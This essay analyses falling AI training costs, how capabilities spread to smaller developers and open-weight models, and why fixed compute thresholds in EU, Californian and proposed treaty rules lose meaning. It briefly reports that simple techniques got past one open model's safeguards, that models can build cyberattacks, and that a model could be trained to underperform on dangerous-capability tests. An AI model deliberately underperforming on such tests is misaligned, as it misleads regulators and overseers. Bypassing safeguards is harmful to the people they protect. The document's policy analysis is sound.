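Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, on H100s that reach 40 per cent of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. Each chip then delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Three years later, a developer who wants a model of the same ability faces these costs:

| | Algorithmic gain 1.6× | Algorithmic gain 3× |
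|---|---|---|
| Computation needed | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cost with a hardware gain of 1.49× | about $1 million | about $160,000 |
| Cost if rents don't fall | $3.4 million | $520,000 |
| Hardware's share of the fall, at 1.49× | 46% | 27% |

Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so hardware's share of the fall in cost is calculated with logarithms, as ln 1.49 ÷ (ln 1.49 + ln algorithmic gain). If algorithms improve 3× a year, hardware supplies roughly a quarter of the fall, and if they improve 1.6× a year, it supplies nearly half. The slower algorithms improve, the more a forecast depends on chip prices. After the rent increases of 2026, the row with unchanged rents is plausible for a developer who has to rent hardware.

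The formula gives absurd results at 60× a year. A single year would cut the cost as much as three years at 3×. After three years, the $14 million run would cost about $20 and need less than 5 × 10^19 FLOP. In January 2026, a run of almost exactly that size produced a model about as capable as GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent for a page. A follower can close a gap of 60× in one year by copying what the leader has just shown to be possible, adopting reasoning methods and learning from the leader's outputs. Most of those steps work only once, so the follower can't repeat them the next year to reach the same ability with a sixtieth of the computation.

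### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

GPT-2 shows how far the cost has fallen, because developers have paid to reach its level of ability twice. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes how AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen nearly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

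The cost kept falling, and by March 2026 the project's own page, *nanochat*, put it at $48. Most of the further saving came from switching to a better dataset. nanochat's *Leaderboard* then lists a record of 1.80 hours, or about $43 at the same rental price, which came entirely from changes that an AI system had found by experimenting on a smaller model. These records are a little noisy. When Karpathy repeated the run with the new dataset seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2, though the average was above it.

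Hardware accounts for a modest part of the fall. According to Gundlach, a TPU v3 device supplied 420 trillion operations per second for $8 an hour. An H100 supplies 989 trillion for about $3, which is 6.3 times as much per dollar, an improvement of 30 per cent a year. That leaves a factor of about 94 for everything else, or 1.9× a year. Byrnes roughly splits this remainder into 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that keeps the chips busier, and 8× from better data. The software gain has a ceiling because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

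At GPT-2's overall rate of 2.5× a year, the cost of the $14 million run would fall to about $900,000 in three years, close to the example's more cautious column. The comparison may overstate progress because GPT-2 was easy to beat. OpenAI probably trained it on the same small collection of web pages ten times or more, and the educational text in nanochat's first dataset may have resembled the benchmark questions. It could also understate progress, since a run of 4 × 10^19 FLOP is too small to benefit much from methods that work best at scale.

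Researchers still disagree about the role of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model designs and public datasets since GPT-2 and found that the datasets contributed more. They warn that it would be naive to conclude that work on models mattered little. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain comes from using data better. OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently on a larger collection of equally mediocre text, and compared with that, better text alone cut the training cost only about two- to fourfold.

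### Starting from someone else's model

The cost formula gives the cost of training a model from random weights. A developer can avoid most of that cost by starting from a model that someone else has already trained.

One way to cut the cost is distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The student can learn to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or it can train on text that the teacher has written, such as worked solutions to problems. Both give a clearer training signal than raw web pages, so the student needs fewer examples. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training computation. If better methods reduced the computation needed by 1.6× a year, they would take more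 than seven years to save as much.

Distillation lowers the cost of reproducing existing abilities but does little to create new ones. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can let much smaller runs reach the same ability, but it doesn't let a developer with 10^25 FLOP go beyond the best teacher. Carefully generated training text can raise this limit somewhat, but a teacher has to exist first, and the student's developer needs access to it. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of the highest scores on the science benchmark fell by 31× a year, while that of the lowest fell by only 1.7×. Distillation may help explain this odd result, because strong new models give developers something to distil, so the abilities that were recently the most expensive can become cheap the fastest.

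Further training of an open-weight model takes even less compute. Suppose a company has trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and published the weights. At six operations per parameter per token, that run took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $9 million at the prices in the worked example. Training the finished model on another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP and costs about $600.

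That is enough to teach a model a specialist vocabulary, a new style or a new kind of task, and some forms of further training do much more. Epoch AI's newsletter cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. For early reasoning models, the gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a tenfold increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, though OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation.

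Reasoning models write far more text for each answer, so they cost more to use. Training them by trial and error also requires generating a great many attempts. Developers publish too little about the computation used in post-training for anyone to work out how fast its cost is falling.

The benefit of further training also depends heavily on what the original model can already do. The newsletter essay suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 and became valuable only with models the size of GPT-4. A billion extra tokens can't replace the broad knowledge a model gains from training on trillions, so somebody still has to pay for the large run. But whenever a company publishes the weights of a stronger model, any later developer can start from those weights without paying for that run.

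## Who gains when training gets cheaper

When training gets cheaper, small developers can afford to train models with abilities that only rich developers' models had before. Rich developers benefit too, because the same money now buys them a better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of both effects to conclude that large investors will probably keep discovering new abilities first, even as everyone else catches up with the older ones.

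### The access effect and the performance effect

The model turns money into performance in two steps. With an investment of i dollars, a developer buys b operations, and with those operations trains an AI model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

f_h is the price-performance of hardware, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance means something developers can measure directly, such as error on unseen text, rather than a practical ability such as solving coding problems.

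As improvements make training cheaper, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect. A given budget also yields higher performance, which is the performance effect. As long as everyone has access to the improvements, they help leaders as well as followers.

Suppose a large company spends $100 million on each training run, a medium one $5 million and a small group $60,000, and these budgets never change. Ability X costs $450 million to train at the start. That cost falls 4.5-fold a year, roughly the combined effect of chips improving by 49 per cent and algorithms improving threefold. The last three columns show what the training each budget buys would have cost at the start.

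| Year | Cost of ability X | Large company | Medium company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $450 million | $100 million | $5 million | $60,000 |
| 1 | $100 million | $450 million | $23 million | $270,000 |
| 3 | $4.9 million | $9.1 billion | $456 million | $5.5 million |
| 6 | $54,000 | $830 billion | $42 billion | $498 million |

The large company reaches ability X in year 1, the medium one in year 3 and the small group in year 6. By then the large company can train a model that would have cost $830 billion at the start, and it still has 20 times the medium company's computing budget.

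With constant budgets, the delay between any two investors is:

delay in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(annual fall in cost)

For the large and medium companies, the delay is ln 20 ÷ ln 4.5, or two years. If algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, costs would fall 2.4-fold a year and the delay would be about three and a half years. Faster progress therefore shortens the time followers need to match any particular ability, but the leader stays just as far ahead in computation.

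### Why large investors tend to be first

Recent experience mostly fits the model. In April 2026 Anthropic, one of the richest AI developers, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places it around seven months ahead of the trend on a combination of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Specialised models are the main exception. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

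For general-purpose models, the leader's advantage continues to matter only if ever smaller reductions in error keep producing new abilities. If a tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the reducible error, a leader with ten times a follower's computation always has four-fifths of the follower's error. Early on, the leader's reducible error might be 0.8 and the follower's 1.0, and much later 0.08 and 0.10. The leader still has the better model, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.02.

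In some fields, spending more on training eventually stops improving performance. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. After leaders reach such a ceiling, cheaper training still brings the same performance within reach of smaller developers (the access effect), and they catch up. Even then, a company with more chips can run more copies of its model, and it may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient.

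Large investors also have to keep spending more to maintain their lead. If the medium company in the example doubled its budget every year and the large one's budget stayed the same, the twentyfold gap would disappear in a little over four years. Leaders have raised their spending quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reports of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Ho thinks the gap between American and Chinese companies is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips and its own production takes time to grow. But no company can multiply its spending indefinitely, and followers will find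 it easier to catch up once the leaders' spending grows more slowly.

The model also assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time, but leading companies keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. A leader can also use its best models to speed up its own research. Secrecy and faster research would both widen its lead, whereas theft or publication of its weights would suddenly erase much of it.

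### Relative and absolute danger

A leader's advantage protects other people only where harm depends on how attackers' abilities compare with defenders'. A company with a better model than the attackers' may fix flaws in its software before the attackers find them. If attackers and defenders improve equally fast, the defenders may be no worse off.

Other abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, are just as dangerous when someone else has a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker system. A model that nobody can control also remains dangerous however capable other models become. The leading companies may recognise the danger and decide not to deploy such a model, but cheaper training will eventually let a less careful developer build one.

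Many abilities fall somewhere between the two. Cybersecurity is partly a contest of relative ability, but a software fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and a better model elsewhere doesn't protect users who are still waiting for the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates shipped.

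For absolute dangers, the number of actors with access matters more than the size of the leader's advantage. If each of n actors independently has a probability q of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent for three actors and 95 per cent for 300. Real actors differ and influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration. But they help to show why year 6 in the earlier example may be more dangerous than year 1, even though the large company's model is by then far stronger than anything the small group can train. Strict oversight of the large company covers only the first part of the period from year 1 to year 6. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many others can reproduce an ability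 the "critical period", which governments could use to build defences.

Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", but that openly available models had become more capable at cyberattacks. According to a February estimate quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continues and open-weight models stay five months behind,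 the length of the tasks that anyone can automate with a downloaded model will also double about every five months.

### The delay before others can run an equivalent model

The delay for running a frontier-level model ends when some developer publishes the weights of an equivalent one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the best open-weight model's score on a general benchmark index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a Claude model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a single reading can be misleading.

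Averaging over many days is more reliable. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to identify the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025.

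The test is lenient towards open-weight models. It counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in just 5 per cent of resampled sets of benchmark scores. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the delay rises to six months. The average gap in scores supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so the average gap of 8 points represents about seven months of progress.

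Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task AI models can complete. Individual models can be further behind. A comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* points out that when METR tested Kimi K2 in November 2025, the model only matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then more than eight months old.

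Cyber abilities also seem to take somewhat longer to spread. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. The networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber version of Epoch's index to assess its successor, GLM-5.3.

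| Source | Basis | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General benchmark index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | Epoch Capabilities Index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber benchmarks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

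All these figures may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so an ability may exist for some time before the measured delay begins.

The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, but that is a weak barrier because users can rent servers. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier, as of August 2025. Shrinking a model that far reduces its performance. In Ho's comparison, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, while smaller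 models trained on its outputs scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion.

The delay before others can run a comparable model also depends on which companies release their weights. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so without the Chinese releases the delay would be almost twice as long. Companies' policies can change, as when Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Ho sees signs that Alibaba is moving toward closed models.

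### The delay before others can train one

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long a developer with a small budget needs to train its own equivalent of a frontier model. The data published with Edwards and Emberson's study allow a rough comparison because they include estimates of training computation for some models.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the Epoch index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training computation. DeepSeek-V3 surpassed the original GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the computation, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 9B nearly matched a June 2023 version of GPT-4 after a year with a fiftieth of the computation. Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so these pairs show only roughly how long models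 trained with less computation take to catch up.

If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year and nothing else helped, a sixfold saving would take about 20 months, an elevenfold saving a little over two years, and a fiftyfold saving three and a half years. DeepSeek's result is close to this pace, but the other two came much sooner. Followers probably save time by learning from what leaders have already done.

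Ho considers how a company with a tenth of a leader's computing power could keep up. It could invent better methods, but leaders can run more experiments and often pay researchers more. It could also copy the leader's methods, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But copying takes experiments too, and the company's own training run might last another three months while the leader moves on. Ho expects distillation to help most, perhaps cutting the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

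Leaders can make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. But five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do the same. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

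Z.ai made GLM-5.3 without a new pre-training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The two models were less than two months apart. Z.ai is an experienced developer, so a small group starting from the same published weights might not do as well.

By the formula above, a group with $60,000 would have to wait about five years before it could afford to train its own equivalent of a leader's $100 million model from random weights, or eight and a half years if costs fell only 2.4-fold a year. Within a few months, it could probably run an equivalent model trained by someone else.

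## Why a fixed computing threshold loses its meaning over time

Over time, a fixed training threshold can miss dangerous models, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation. It can also cover ordinary models, because falling costs let more developers train at any given scale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the European Union's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a later and more capable model, took about a sixth as much, so an official who relied only on the threshold would examine GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.

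How soon an ability slips under the line depends on the yearly algorithmic gain, g. If the ability takes C operations today and the threshold is T, then:

years until it falls below the threshold = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take only 10^25 in about two years. If it falls by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same drop will take about five years.

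### More models above the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 published models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. The 33 already included models that nobody would now place near the frontier, such as Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large. Epoch AI calls only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. For many of the others, it estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

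Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed computing thresholds. They projected the total computation available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of recent years. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. In April 2025, the counts were about 30 and 2.

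Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528. The median count doubles roughly every year and would reach about 120 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

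The number of models that the law will cover may differ from these counts. The EU's rules don't apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, for example, while companies that modify other people's models could add to the total. But a regulator with enough staff for 30 models will struggle to oversee 165, many of them well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

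### More ability below it

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued in 2024 that a regulator who leaves the threshold alone catches more and more small companies, while one who raises it misses models that do the same things with less computation. Eighteen months after GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

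Efficient designs can keep a capable model below a fixed computing threshold. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model from Z.ai with 744 billion parameters, of which only 40 billion are active for any one token. Only active parameters count in the formula for training computation, so the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Unless Z.ai used more than that, GLM-5 is below a threshold that Epoch AI estimates the company's much older GLM-4 exceeded. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a later model in the series, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyber exploits and block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it tested for comparison.

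Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and the versions post-trained from it as one model, so a gain in ability like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 wouldn't change the count.

### A treaty with much lower limits

A legislator worried mainly about training runs below the threshold could start with a very low one. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further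 with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty also sets a cluster threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips. States would have to register larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* puts the price of hardware at the threshold at roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compares it to a well-funded university lab's cluster.

The ban would start a little below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit is so low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws can't be used to work it out, since they predict a model's error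 rather than its practical abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thought that the frontier models of 2025 weren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake.

MIRI acknowledges that the limits are a gamble. The upper limit is safe only if 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty starts. The lower limit is safe only if 10^22 FLOP isn't enough even with any methods people later develop illegally.

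Low limits are also hard to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips are far easier to notice than 1,000, and that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it gives more weight to the danger of setting the limits too high. Its main reassurance is that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is longer than any previous training run, and somebody might detect it in that time. That estimate assumes the chips work at half their peak 8-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take about four years.

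### How the treaty's limits would age

Algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware affect the FLOP limits and the cluster threshold differently. As algorithms improve, a developer can train an equally capable model in the same time on a smaller cluster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training that takes 16 H100-equivalents now could be done with about 5 in a year and 2 in two years. Both limits therefore become too high unless they are lowered.

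Hardware progress makes a training run of 10^24 FLOP cheaper, so more people can afford it, but it doesn't change what the resulting model can do. If performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from $500,000 to about $70,000 in five years. A threshold set at 16 H100-equivalents would still cover the same computing capacity, but it would take fewer chips to reach it. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips already exceed it.

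| Years from now | Cluster with the effect of 16 H100-equivalents today, if g = 3 | Same, if g = 1.6 | Price of 16 H100-equivalents, falling at 49% growth in price-performance | Same, at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 10 | $336,000 | $385,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.3 | $225,000 | $296,000 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.5 | $68,000 | $135,000 |

After two years of both effects at the faster rates, the hardware that matters would be about two H100-equivalents and cost around $25,000. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a cluster threshold lowered to that level would start to cover computers that people own for other reasons. The result depends heavily on g, as the last row of the table shows. If g is 3, less than a tenth of one chip would be enough after five years, and a cluster threshold would be meaningless. If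 g is 1.6, the threshold would have to fall about tenfold over the same period.

MIRI expected one or two years to pass before such a treaty could take effect, and more than one year has already passed. The draft therefore lets the treaty's technical body change the thresholds. It also restricts research into more efficient training, which would slow the changes in the second and third columns if the restrictions worked.

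### What a training total leaves out

Some of a model's ability comes from computation that happens after training. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or a user can run the same prompt many times and keep the best result. This works especially well when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent, with no extra training computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers could deliberately shift computation from training to use and get an equally capable system with less training computation.

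A second threshold for computation during use would be hard to design, because the total amount of computation indicates little about how dangerous the use is. AISI allowed attempts of up to 100 million tokens in its simulated cyberattacks. At two operations per active parameter per token, an attempt of that length by a model with 40 billion active parameters takes roughly 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's training threshold. A popular and harmless chatbot service can use far more computation over its lifetime than its training did.

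Specialised biological models pose a different problem because they need so little computation to begin with. Epoch AI found no biology model at or above 10^25 FLOP. Even the 2023 order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10^23, was about a thousand times more than AlphaFold had needed. According to the journal article, an outsider probably could not verify how much of a model's data was biological, and probably no one could say what share should bring a model under the rule. The article also states that the computation needed may be so low that no threshold is practical.

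The article's most worrying example is MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers reversed its goal to search for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. MegaSyn works with molecules rather than biological sequences, so the order's lower threshold presumably wouldn't have applied to it, however large it was.

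### Export limits on fast computers in the 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when exporters needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the government raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and for military buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia it was 2,000 MTOPS. That limit rose to 6,500 in 1999, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, more than doubling each year on average. The increases mostly followed what manufacturers were selling in large numbers, since it made little sense to restrict machines that anyone could buy elsewhere.

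Buyers could also link ordinary machines, each below the limit, into a cluster well above it. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which conducts audits for Congress, judged the system ineffective for this reason. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure of computer performance.

Unlike the old export limits, a training threshold applies to the total computation in a run, so a developer can't escape it by linking many small machines, although doing so may make the run harder to find. A cluster threshold is more like the export limits because it also requires choosing a speed, and the one in the 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre. Officials kept raising the export limit because fast computers had become common. The same argument is made for raising the EU's threshold, but it doesn't show whether the machines or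 models have become less dangerous.

### Hooker's critique and the first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that existing compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. MIRI cites her paper for each of the three weaknesses it admits in its own approach: computation tracks a model's ability only roughly, the way post-training and use add to that ability is poorly understood, and the rules for counting operations are still ambiguous.

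Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler claim only that training computation is currently the most suitable metric for a first filter, one that picks out models that deserve further scrutiny.

Treating the threshold as a filter deals well with one of the two failures. If an ordinary model exceeds the threshold, the regulator examines it, finds nothing alarming and has lost some time. But a filter can't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, since nobody examines it. The filter argument also does little for the MIRI treaty, whose upper limit is a ban, so a mistake there either outlaws a harmless model or permits a catastrophic one.

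### Moving the line

The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold on a schedule. The journal article cites a survey that found American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, proposes regular reviews with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. The draft treaty goes further and lets the head of its technical body make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without the approval of its governing council. Speed matters because a threefold annual gain would make the original limits 27 times too generous in the three years between the treaty's planned review conferences.

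The EU's experience suggests that the power to revise a threshold isn't enough. The European Commission can raise or lower the number, or add further thresholds, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to one, and the number in the law was the same in July. Revision is difficult partly because companies want predictable rules. It must also be difficult because the two failures call for opposite changes. A higher threshold would relieve companies with ordinary models, while a lower one would keep up with better algorithms.

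Kumar and Manning consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady number that a regulator could plan for. However, the threshold rises with the leader's spending. If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year while the computation needed for a fixed ability falls threefold, the ratio between the two grows 12- to 15-fold a year. Such a rule would suit a regulator who wants to watch the newest abilities, but it would be a poor way to control an ability that stays dangerous after the leaders have moved beyond it.

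A threshold in dollars also loses its meaning over time. SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the effective limit on computation rises. If training costs fall 4.5-fold a year, an ability that costs $450 million to train today would cost $100 million after one year, and the rule would no longer cover it. The cost test protects small companies from paperwork by exempting the runs that spread old abilities.

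Other proposals adjust the threshold for efficiency, as an index adjusts prices for inflation. A law could refer to 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute", and the raw number would fall as algorithms improved. Of these moving thresholds, only this one follows ability rather than spending. But it requires an official rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year. After three years, the adjusted threshold would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 1.6× and 3.7 × 10^23 at 3×. Choosing the higher of these two modest rates would bring in many more models, since Epoch AI knew of at least 324 above 10^23 FLOP in 2025. Progress may also differ between small and large runs, and a leading company can keep its best methods secret, so a single rate wouldn't be right for every developer.

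### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than a computing threshold does. The Commission can already use them, along with a model's number of users or its access to tools, to designate models below the EU's threshold. But the journal article lists several weaknesses in these tests. Evaluators have no standard method, and small changes in a prompt can alter the score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Showing that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than showing that it has one, especially when later post-training might bring the ability out.

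The more basic objection to tests is that they need a finished model, and MIRI argues for counting operations because by then it may be too late. Tests are also expensive, so a regulator would still need a cheap way to decide which of several hundred models to test first, and the amount of computation used in training is the obvious candidate. The draft treaty combines the two methods by having its technical body test new models to decide where to set the training limits.

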